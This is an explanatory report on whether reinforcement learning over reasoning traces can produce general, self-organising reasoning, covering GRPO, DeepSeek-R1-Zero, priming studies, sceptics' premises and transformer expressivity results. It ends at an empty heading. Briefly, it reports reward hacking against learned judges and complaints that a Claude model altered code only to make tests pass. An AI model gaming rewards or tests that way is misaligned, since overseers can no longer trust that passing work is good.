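# Can reinforcement learning on reasoning traces produce general, self-organising reasoning?

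## How language models are trained to reason by reinforcement learning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. Since 2024, developers have produced such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This method has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. Some researchers think rewarding right answers is too crude to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), however much computation is used. Others expect that more of the same training, over more kinds of task, will be enough.

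### From predicting text to writing out steps

A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce text, software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. It has a great deal of knowledge and skill, but no particular tendency to answer questions. Given an exam question, it may write an answer or the next exam question. Developers therefore usually add supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on the same next-token prediction using worked demonstrations, and then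 reinforcement learning.

Getting a model to write out its steps is an older idea than training it to do so. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few solved problems before a new question and let the model continue the text. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the solved problems included only answers, the model answered 27. When they also included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The text between the question and the final answer is the reasoning trace.

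Writing out the steps before answering should help because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. An immediate answer has to come from a single pass, whereas a trace spreads the work over many passes, and each step can use the results of earlier ones. To test whether the extra computation alone explained the gain, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots, as long as the equation it needed, before answering. Accuracy was about the same as with no steps, so the content of the steps matters. Asking for the reasoning after the answer did no better, so the steps also need to come first. This counts against the idea that they merely call up relevant knowledge.

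In those experiments the gain appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains. Wei and colleagues also read 50 traces in which one large model had reached the right answer, and found the reasoning sound in 48. This is encouraging for any method that checks only the answer. But nobody had yet trained that model with rewards for right answers regardless of the reasoning, and the proportion of sound traces might not hold after such training.

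### One round of training

Unlike prompting, reasoning-trace training changes the model's parameters. It uses reinforcement learning on traces that the model writes, with a reward that depends mainly on whether the outcome is right.

In each round, the training software picks a question and has the model answer it several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ. A checker gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The software then calculates how far each attempt's reward is above or below the group's average. It adjusts the model's parameters to make every token in the above-average attempts more probable where it appeared, and every token in the below-average attempts less probable. The next round uses the updated model. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from a base model by reinforcement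 learning alone, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 16 attempts per question, 32 questions per step and 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to twice that later in training.

In symbols, let $x$ be the question, $y$ an attempt, $R(y)$ its reward, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes $y$. The aim is to raise the expected reward. The direction in which to move the parameters is the gradient of that expectation:

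$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The first line is the basic policy-gradient formula ("policy" is the field's word for the model as a chooser of actions). The expectation on the right-hand side is over attempts sampled from the model, so it can be estimated by averaging over such attempts. The checker can be a black box, since the formula uses only its verdicts. The second line shows how one verdict on a whole attempt applies to every token, because the log-probability of a trace is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The baseline $b$ can be any number that does not depend on the attempt being judged. The probabilities of all possible attempts always sum to one, so the term with $b$ averages to zero. Subtracting a well-chosen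 baseline therefore makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average.

Algorithms differ in how they get the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the earlier standard, trains a second network to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) observed that this second network is typically about as large as the model itself, and hard to make accurate at each token when the reward arrives only at the end. Its replacement, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), takes the average reward of the group as the baseline and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage of attempt $i$ among $G$ attempts:

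$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Every token in the attempt receives this number. GRPO also limits how much an update can gain from a large change in a token's probability, and DeepSeekMath added a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Some later recipes, including *AgentMath* (2025), drop the penalty to allow more exploration.

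Strictly, the group average depends on the attempt being scored, because that attempt is part of the group. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this only rescales the advantage by a constant. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it gives very hard and very easy questions more weight than they would have if training simply maximised the success rate.

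Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the update moves probability from the wrong attempts towards the correct ones. If a correct attempt contains a mistake that the model later fixed, the tokens of that mistake also get +1.73. If a wrong attempt has nineteen good steps and one mistake, the update lowers the probability of all twenty steps. The updates therefore favour good steps over bad ones only on average, over many attempts.

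| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | Standard deviation of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.331 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.433 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.331 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

GRPO gives a correct attempt a large weight when few attempts in its group are correct, but the group as a whole changes the model most when half its attempts are right and half are wrong. Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplied by the difference between the average gradient of the right attempts and that of the wrong ones.

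If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, and so are the average and the standard deviation. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, so every advantage comes out as 0. The reward therefore doesn't change the model's parameters, and the model doesn't become less likely to repeat the failures. The advantages are also 0 when all eight attempts succeed, but this matters less because the model can already solve the problem.

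Such silent groups are common. With eight attempts per problem, a model that solves a problem with probability $p$ produces a silent group with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, which is 66% for a problem it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick calculated from published solve rates that 44% of groups would be silent on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems. The share will be lower if a developer chooses problems to suit the model. The system in *DAPO* (2025) discards silent groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. This saves computation on the update, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it discards the hardest problems almost by design and concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. Larger groups are less often silent. With 64 attempts instead of eight, the chance falls below 4% for the problem solved one time in twenty. No group size helps with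 a problem the model never solves, so the method has to start from a model that sometimes succeeds.

### Where the rewards come from

*Tülu 3* (2024) introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which an automatic check supplies the reward. In mathematics, the check usually compares the final answer with a known one. DeepSeek had its model put the answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a simple program could find it. For programming problems, the check runs the code against a set of tests. DeepSeek added a second reward of equal weight for placing the reasoning between designated tags, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning.

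Formal mathematics permits a stricter check than comparing the final answer with a known one. A proof checker such as Isabelle verifies the whole argument, accepting a proof only if each step follows by rule from what came before. But a person or a model must first state the problem in the checker's language.

Essays and advice have no such test, so developers use other models as judges. Some judges are networks trained on human preferences, and others are ordinary language models that grade an answer against a written rubric. DeepSeek trained a helpfulness judge on 66,000 pairs of answers for the later stages of training DeepSeek-R1. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against the judge led to reward hacking, in which the model's score rose without its answers improving. For the same reason, the company did not use neural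 judges for mathematics, code and logic.

Rule-based checks are harder to fool, but models can still fool them. Interconnects' 2025 talk *Crafting a good (reasoning) model* describes complaints that one of Anthropic's Claude models would alter code just to make the tests pass, and attributes this behaviour to a reward based only on passing tests.

### From exam questions to tasks with tools

An RL environment is a task together with the tools the model may use and the check that scores its attempt. A mathematics problem needs only a question and an answer key, but fixing a fault in a large program requires files to open, commands to run and a way to tell whether the fault is gone. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, give examples of environments. One is a copy of a software project from when a test was failing, with the test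 suite as the check. Another is an imitation of Airbnb's website, where the model must click and type to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for given dates, and the check compares its answer with the right one.

AgentMath applies GRPO's group-normalised advantage unchanged to whole attempts, which include tool calls as well as written reasoning. SWE-RL, described in the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), applied the method to real software repairs by comparing the model's patch with the one that had fixed the problem. The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues checked by people. The reward takes little compute, but it measures similarity to one known repair, and a fault may have several good ones.

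Mathematics and code came first because they were easy to check. By the time of Barber and Denain's interviews, the growth was in office work, such as filing expense reports or building spreadsheets, and in longer tasks that run across several programs. Environments for these tasks are expensive and need careful design. Several interviewees put the price of a single task at roughly 200 to 2,000 dollars, and the company Mechanize estimated that developers then spend about 2,400 dollars on computation to train on each one. More than one interviewee wanted tasks that the current model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. If every attempt in a group fails, the model gets no training signal from that group. One interviewee suggested still including some tasks the model always fails, since progress on easier ones can bring them within reach. Checks also get weaker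 as tasks grow. One researcher remarked that many different programs pass the same tests, and some are much better designed than others.

### Computation at the time of use

Models use computation when answering as well as during training. This inference compute grows with the length and number of a model's reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the o1 model, reported that o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose smoothly with both more reinforcement learning and more time on each problem. The charts plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation.

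The same announcement shows that o1 scores higher when it generates more traces per problem. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt each, 83% when the most common answer among 64 attempts was used, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts, all with the same model parameters. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general model, solved 12% on average. A reasoning model's score therefore means little without the number of attempts. Researchers often report pass@k, which Yue, Chen and colleagues define in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* as the share of problems a model can solve within k attempts.

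### From o1 to 2026, and what developers keep to themselves

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek published a full recipe for a comparable model in January 2025. By the middle of that year nearly every large developer offered a reasoning model, according to Interconnects, and OpenAI had pushed reinforcement learning further to make o3. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than a billion dollars on RL environments over the next year. In July 2026 Bay and Yearick called GRPO the workhorse of verifiable reasoning training, and reinforcement learning is still one stage in training the flagship models of late 2026.

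Exactly how the leading companies train models to reason is mostly unknown. OpenAI's announcement of o1 named no algorithm and did not disclose the amount of training computation or the number of problems. The company also withheld the raw reasoning traces, partly for competitive advantage, and showed users model-written summaries instead. Interconnects repeats a claim by the analyst Dylan Patel that o1 had the same base model as GPT-4o, but OpenAI's announcement does not confirm this. If the claim is true, the jump from 12% to 74% is a fairly clean measure of what the later training added. The trade in training environments is just as secretive, and some sellers do not know how their customers use them. *Tülu 3* called the data and recipes for training beyond the base model both the most important part of model building and the least transparent. Most controlled experiments on reasoning-trace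 training therefore use open models, which are often much smaller than the commercial ones, and it is debatable whether their results hold for frontier models.

### What counts as AGI

Here, AGI means a system that can learn and do nearly all the intellectual work people do, including original research. Authors define the term differently, and the definition affects the answer to this report's question. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the total score. On its tests, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

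Adding up scores for different abilities is contentious. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets excellence in one ability hide the complete absence of another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) interprets the definition as requiring parity in every ability. The systems tested in 2025 fail that standard regardless of their total scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure human-level rather than economy-level AI, and a system could meet either standard without the other. Few well-educated adults do original research, so a machine could match them on all ten abilities and still fall short of AGI in the sense used here. A machine that proved new theorems but could not hear might come close to AGI in this sense while scoring badly on their measure. The two definitions agree on the importance of memory. A system that retains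 nothing from one week's work to the next cannot learn a job the way people do, however well it reasons within a single trace.

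## What general self-organising reasoning would be, and how far it has been seen

A model that does well on competition mathematics may have learned a general way of tackling problems, or many methods that each suit one kind of problem. Exam scores alone do not show which it has learned, and the dispute over reasoning-trace training is largely about which the training can produce. Self-organising reasoning here means the general kind. Researchers seldom use the phrase (DeepSeek writes of "self-evolution"), and the working definition below is meant to let both sides state their disagreement.

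### Three conditions

Reasoning is general and self-organising, in this sense, if it meets three conditions:

1. The trainers did not specify the ways of reasoning. They neither demonstrated them nor rewarded them directly.
2. The ways of reasoning work together on unfamiliar kinds of problem, as well as on new examples of familiar kinds.
3. The ways of reasoning can correct and extend themselves. The system detects that a method is failing, repairs or replaces it, and builds new methods out of old ones.

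The weak reading of the first condition requires only that the trainers did not specify a reasoning habit, while the strong reading also requires that the habit is missing from the pretraining text. Pretraining text contains many passages in which people check a result, find a mistake and start again, so a model that begins to do this under reinforcement learning, without its trainers specifying it, meets only the weak reading. The strong reading is too strict as a test for AGI, because people learn much of their reasoning from parents, teachers and books and would fail it too. It still matters for whether training can lead a model to ways of reasoning that nobody has written down.

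To meet the third condition, a model must correct its way of reasoning, not just individual mistakes. Fixing a wrong sign corrects only a result. The model would also have to detect that it often loses signs in one kind of substitution, and adopt a check for that.

### Skills, elicitation and continual learning

A large enough set of separately trained skills can look like general reasoning. The difference shows only on problems outside the set, and it is often unclear where the set ends. *DeepSeek-R1* lists among its training puzzles the 24 game, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In Countdown, a common test of reasoning models, the player might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. If a model trained on the 24 game then succeeded at Countdown, it would have solved problems it never met in training. This would still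 be weak evidence for the second condition, because one narrow method, trying combinations until something fits, is enough for both games.

Elicitation, which makes a model reliably use an ability it already had, is harder to separate from self-organising reasoning. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It then solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the problem more than a third of the time. In one sense training only elicited the steps, since the base model could already take each of them, but in practice nobody could have got the full solution from the base model. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether an ability is a single step or the whole chain. The first condition does not settle this, because it concerns who specified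 the methods, not how rarely the base model used them.

Continual learning is the lasting acquisition of knowledge and skills during use, after training has ended. A model can reason flexibly within a trace without it, and a system can store every fact it meets without reasoning well. A software agent that writes a report after each experiment and reads its old reports before planning the next one extends its reasoning to some degree, because its later traces build on earlier ones even though its parameters never change. How far this can go depends on whether notes can convey skills as well as facts. A note can record that one setting failed, but it may not be able to convey the judgement of someone who has tuned hundreds of models.

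### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

The best-known evidence on the first condition comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek presented in January 2025 and again that September in *Nature*. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that the company deliberately left out supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. Human solutions often omit the checking and second thoughts that went into them. The rewards depended only on the answer and the format.

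During training, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, the mathematics competition on which OpenAI had tested o1, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Majority voting over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The gains were largest on hard problems. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH collection, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90 to 95% and stayed there. The traces also lengthened steadily, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although no reward depended on length.

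DeepSeek also counted how often the traces used ten words, chosen by three experts, that suggest reconsidering, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) likewise treats "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent signs that a model is reconsidering what it has written.

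DeepSeek's name for this change, the "aha moment", comes from one trace by an intermediate version of the model. The problem was to find the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x, \qquad a>1.$$

Guo and colleagues describe a model that, while solving an equation, squared both sides, rearranged, squared again and reached a fourth-degree equation. Later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the beginning. The paper presents this as a sign that reinforcement learning can produce advanced problem-solving strategies in a model given only the right incentives.

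The observations support the weak reading of the first condition, with reservations. DeepSeek reports the rise in reflective words as a count, and a longer trace will contain more of almost any word. The surge in "wait" also came at about the time the engineers doubled the maximum length of an attempt, at step 8,200, when both trace length and accuracy jumped. The higher limit may account for part of what looks like a spontaneous discovery. In the famous trace, the algebra that DeepSeek prints before the interruption is correct, and the excerpt ends with the model repeating its first steps. The excerpt shows the model going over its work again, but not catching an error.

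Some of the behaviour that emerged was clearly unintended. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, which made its reasoning hard to read. When DeepSeek tested a reward for keeping to one language on a smaller model, mathematics scores held steady and coding scores fell slightly.

The later model DeepSeek-R1 provides better evidence that long, self-revising traces help solve problems. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, *DeepSeek-R1* reports a success rate of 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. The model used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7%, and taking the most common of 16 answers barely helped it, even though the 16 attempts together used more tokens than one attempt by DeepSeek-R1. A later step in a trace can use or reject an earlier one, which is not possible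 across separate attempts. The comparison is imperfect because the two models also differ in their pretraining, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes got stuck in a wrong line of reasoning. Still, the results suggest that trained models meet the easier part of the third condition, correction within a trace. They do not show a model improving its methods from one problem to the next.

### What the base model contributed

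The strong reading is much harder to support because DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had already trained on a large volume of reasoning traces, which DeepSeek acknowledges were in the mathematics and code it collected. The full training data was 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and electronic books. DeepSeek did not deliberately add machine-written text, but it found that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, so the traces could have come from ordinary worked solutions and arguments, but not from o1. DeepSeek says the base model could already generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones.

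Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, studied DeepSeek-V3-Base and the Qwen2.5 family, which many teams had used to try to reproduce DeepSeek's result. They found self-reflection in base models before any reinforcement learning. If the habit was already there, the reward made it more frequent and perhaps better timed, but did not create it.

Liu and colleagues also cast doubt on length as a sign of better reasoning, because they found a bias in GRPO that can make wrong answers steadily longer. The bias arises if the software averages each update over the tokens of an attempt. A wrong answer of 2,000 tokens then gets half the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, so training discourages long failures less than short ones. Traces can therefore grow without the extra text improving the answers, and longer traces alone are weak evidence of better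 reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy rose along with the length of its traces, so the bias cannot fully explain that case.

A related question is why the same kind of training helps some models more than others. Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trace much of the difference to four habits that a model may or may not show before reinforcement learning begins:

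- verification, or checking intermediate results;
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that is failing;
- subgoal setting, or dividing a problem into smaller ones;
- backward chaining, or working from the desired result towards the starting point.

Models that tended towards these habits improved under reinforcement learning. Models that lacked them also made significant gains if they were first given a small amount of fine-tuning on examples of the habits, which the researchers call priming. Because priming changed the outcome, the researchers describe the habits as a cause of improvement.

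This result can support either side of the dispute. It suggests that reward alone does not easily produce the habits in a model that starts without them, at least in the training that researchers typically run. Priming also violates the first condition, because the trainers then specify the ways of reasoning. But a modest amount of priming was enough, and a stronger base model may need none.

It is also uncertain whether the four habits amount to anything like a general method. Gandhi and colleagues call the list incomplete, suggest analogy and awareness of one's own knowledge as other candidates, and expect the useful habits to differ between mathematics, programming, games and creative writing. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which tracked the habits during reinforcement learning on a range of open base models, replaced backward chaining, which was not relevant to its tasks, with enumeration (listing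 every case). If each kind of task rewards different habits, training could produce a collection of specialised routines. To meet the second condition, a model would also need some way to choose among them on a problem unlike any in training.

### Dialogue inside a single trace

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, propose that the habits belong to a larger pattern, in which reasoning models have learned to imitate a conversation between people with different views. They collected traces on 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from comparable models without reasoning training. A separate language model marked where each trace contained questions and answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between views, or attempts to reconcile them. Its labels agreed substantially with a human rater's.

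At equal trace length, DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3, its conventionally trained counterpart, to pose a question and answer it. It was 21.3 points more likely to shift perspective and 19.1 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views. The gaps were wider for QwQ-32B. DeepSeek-R1's traces were also more conversational on harder problems.

DeepSeek-R1 is the wrong model for testing the first condition. Before its reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned it on thousands of traces in a conversational, first-person style. To make these traces, the company had people and another model rewrite output from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mainly because users found that style more engaging. *DeepSeek-R1* cautions that the model's vivid reasoning reflects heuristics its engineers built in. The trainers therefore deliberately introduced some of the dialogue that Kim and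 colleagues measured.

In a more relevant experiment, Kim and colleagues trained small base models on Countdown and on identifying misinformation, rewarding only accuracy and format. Self-questioning and shifts of perspective still became more common, which again satisfies the weak reading. Accuracy rose faster, especially early in training, when models were first fine-tuned on conversational traces rather than monologues. This fits what Gandhi and colleagues found with priming. It doesn't change the case for the strong reading, because pretraining text contains many arguments between people.

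Kim and colleagues also tested whether the conversational manner helps. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into thousands of features. One feature was active on expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. The researchers strengthened it while a small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output worked on 1,024 Countdown problems. Accuracy doubled, from 27.1% to 54.8%. Verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining also increased, but in the researchers' statistical model they accounted for less than a quarter of the total effect.

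Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy only to 23.8%. If simulated debate were the main source of the model's ability, accuracy should have fallen further. The doubling of accuracy when the feature was strengthened also weakens the case that training creates new abilities. Strengthening a feature teaches the model nothing, so in this case, at least, a large improvement in reasoning came from eliciting abilities the model already had but was not using.

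### The case against, in five premises

Reasoning-trace training has thus produced useful habits that its trainers did not ask for, probably by strengthening what the base model already contained. Sceptics doubt that more of this training would lead to general reasoning, let alone AGI. Their case, reconstructed here from several authors, rests on five premises. Few of these authors hold all five, and some of the support comes from people who are enthusiastic about the method.

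1. Blind search will not find a general learning procedure. Training tries variations on what the model already does and keeps those that score well. The score does not indicate where a better way of learning might lie, and half of such a procedure may be no more useful than none.
2. The reward carries too little information. A trace of many thousands of tokens earns a single verdict, which does not identify the step that decided the outcome.
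3. Training mostly elicits. It makes a model use more reliably what pretraining had already put there.
4. Gains stay near checkable tasks. A model improves at mathematics and programming, where software can score its attempts, and much less at work whose quality is a matter of judgement.
5. Nothing learned in use lasts. The model's parameters are fixed once training ends, so whatever it works out in a trace is gone when the trace is.

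DeepSeek's researchers themselves support the third premise, since Guo and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as unlocking potential that is already in the pretrained model. Yue and colleagues support it more directly by comparing trained models with their base models over many attempts. But the premise alone is not evidence against AGI. If pretraining on the record of human thought has already given the base model a general way of reasoning, reinforcement learning would only need to elicit it. The sceptic must also claim that the base model has no general way of reasoning.

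The third premise also changes the meaning of the first. A search that starts from a base model containing many human methods is less blind than making random changes to a computer program. Anyone who holds both premises has to say the search works well close to what the base model already does and fails further away.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an early example of the fourth premise. It was trained mostly on tasks that can be checked automatically, and it remained weak at writing and answering open questions. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, compared with 58.6% for its base model. Guo and colleagues say that scaling up pure reinforcement learning remains an open challenge for complex tasks that lack a reliable reward. They do not regard this as permanent, and hope for better reward models.

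Thane Ruthenis goes further in *A Bear Case*, an essay from early 2025. He expects reinforcement learning to turn language models into tools that are reliable for particular tasks but fail outside them. He pictures a model's competence as a set of separate points in the space of problems, each with a small neighbourhood around it. As evidence, he says that a model may do one task superbly and fail at a very similar one, even though any person who could do the first could do the second. This bears on the second condition, because a general way of reasoning should not leave such gaps.

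Some of the essay's evidence is dated. The agents Ruthenis cites, which broke down on complex software or got stuck in loops while playing games, were models from early 2025. His claim about gaps between similar tasks does not depend on those examples and can be tested on newer models. He also acknowledged that his other predictions might fail if such models went on to solve mathematics.

The fifth premise is the least disputed as a description of today's standard method. People do dispute how much it matters, given that a system can keep notes and its developer can retrain it.

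### Never, too expensively, or only with added parts

Someone who accepts all five premises could still conclude that reasoning-trace training can never yield AGI, that it could do so only with an impractical amount of resources, or that it can do so only with added parts.

It is difficult to derive from the first four premises that the method can never produce AGI. A language model normally gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so sampling could eventually produce any trace within the length limit. An argument for impossibility would have to show something else, for instance that no setting of the model's parameters could carry out a general learning procedure. The fifth premise gives a more direct argument. If AGI must keep learning during use, and the method stops all learning when training ends, then the method alone cannot produce AGI. This argument fails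 if written notes are an adequate substitute for learning during use.

The first two premises better support a conclusion about how much computation a search needs. A search the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, with its millions of attempts, could find the twenty-step solution in the earlier example. A two-hundred-step solution would take about 10⁶⁰ attempts on average, which is beyond any conceivable amount of computation. Real training has better odds, because success on easier problems makes success on harder ones more likely. The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether a model can reach a general way of reasoning through a series of intermediate achievements that each earn a reward.

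Ruthenis draws the mildest of the three conclusions. He thinks no known way of improving language models leads to AGI, but that only a few insights are missing, and he guesses that finding them will take 5 to 15 years. The missing part might be a slight change to the architecture, or a new design that combines neural networks with explicit symbols. This leaves room for reasoning-trace training as one component of a larger system. It can be hard to distinguish this conclusion from the view that scaling is enough, because developers already train models with tools. For example, if a developer gives a model a place to keep notes and rewards it for using them well, a sceptic can call that an added part, while a defender can call it one more RL environment.

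Defenders of scaling reply that better base models produce good attempts more often, and that training on enough different tasks favours methods that work across all of them. They argue that the five premises describe the method at its present size and do not set a limit on it. This view is a form of the scaling hypothesis that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends.

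## Whether trial and error over reasoning traces can find a general way of thinking

The sceptics' first premise is that blind search will not find a general learning procedure. This could be true because traces cannot express such a procedure, because training cannot reach it from where the base model starts, or because the reward favours narrower tricks that score just as well. Theorists have largely ruled out the first reason by showing that traces can express such a procedure. The other two depend on what the base model already does and which tasks the developer chooses.

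### What a trace can express

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers, each working on all the tokens in parallel. This limits how many operations they can perform in sequence for each token, which is a handicap when each step of a problem depends on the one before. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and shuffles the cups many times. A model that has to name the final cup immediately must combine all the shuffles within its fixed number of layers. If it can write down the ball's position after each shuffle, it only has to work out one shuffle at a time.

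Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much computing power the written steps add. Their results concern what a transformer can compute with the best possible parameters as the input length $n$ grows. The limits on short traces depend on some standard but unproved assumptions about computation.

| Steps written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
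|---|---|
| None | Only problems that suit very shallow parallel circuits; it cannot follow every finite-state process, such as the cups |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at best; it still cannot tell whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| About $n$ | Any finite-state process |
| About $n^2$ | Whether a path connects two points in such a network |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

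In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, using one token per machine step. At each step, the model finds in the trace what the machine last wrote at the relevant place in its memory, works out the next move and writes it down. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce a trace of $t$ tokens in roughly $t^2 + n^2$ steps, where $n$ is the input length. Both can therefore solve the same problems in polynomial time.

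In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied two tasks from school mathematics, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They proved, under a similar conjecture, that a transformer of fixed depth cannot give the answers directly unless its size grows faster than any power of the input length. If it writes out the steps, a transformer with five layers can evaluate expressions of any length, and one with four layers can solve the equations. They also trained small transformers on these tasks and two others. Models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those trained on enough worked solutions learned the whole procedure and could apply it to longer problems than they had seen.

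These theorems are a poor guide to where a real model will fail. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) discusses a bound by Chen, Peng and Wu on tasks that need $L$ successive stages. The bound guarantees that a transformer answering directly will fail on inputs of $n$ tokens if its capacity, measured as $H \times d \times p$, is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$. Here $H$ is the number of attention heads, the parts that gather information from other tokens, $d$ is the size of the vectors they work with, and $p$ is the number of bits of precision. Even for $L = 1$ and a small capacity of 65,536, the guarantee applies only to inputs of at least $65{,}536^{16}$ tokens, or about $10^{77}$. The positive results are idealised too, since Merrill and Sabharwal assume a simplified form of attention and a slightly altered architecture.

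In practice, traces also have a maximum length. In their survey of this research, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) allow inputs of any length, as is usual, but note that real models have a fixed maximum, such as 256,000 tokens. A method that takes $n^2$ steps on an input of $n$ tokens would reach DeepSeek-R1-Zero's original limit of 32,768 tokens when the input is about 180 tokens long, ignoring constant factors.

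Even so, the result shows that fixed parameters don't prevent a model from inventing a method within a trace and then following it. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program written on their tape. A transformer that imitates one can carry out any procedure written in its context, including one it has just written itself. If general reasoning is a reasonably short computation, some setting of the parameters can produce it.

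Some people who expect a lot from scaling make this argument without overstating it. They say scaling can lead to general intelligence only if the training method keeps working as it grows, which many earlier methods did not. The models must also be able to represent the necessary computation, and developers must be able to afford enough growth to bring out the new abilities. Long traces probably meet the requirement about representation. Meeting it is necessary but doesn't show that scaling will lead to general intelligence, since an untrained transformer with random parameters meets it equally well.

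### Brute force and the evolution analogy

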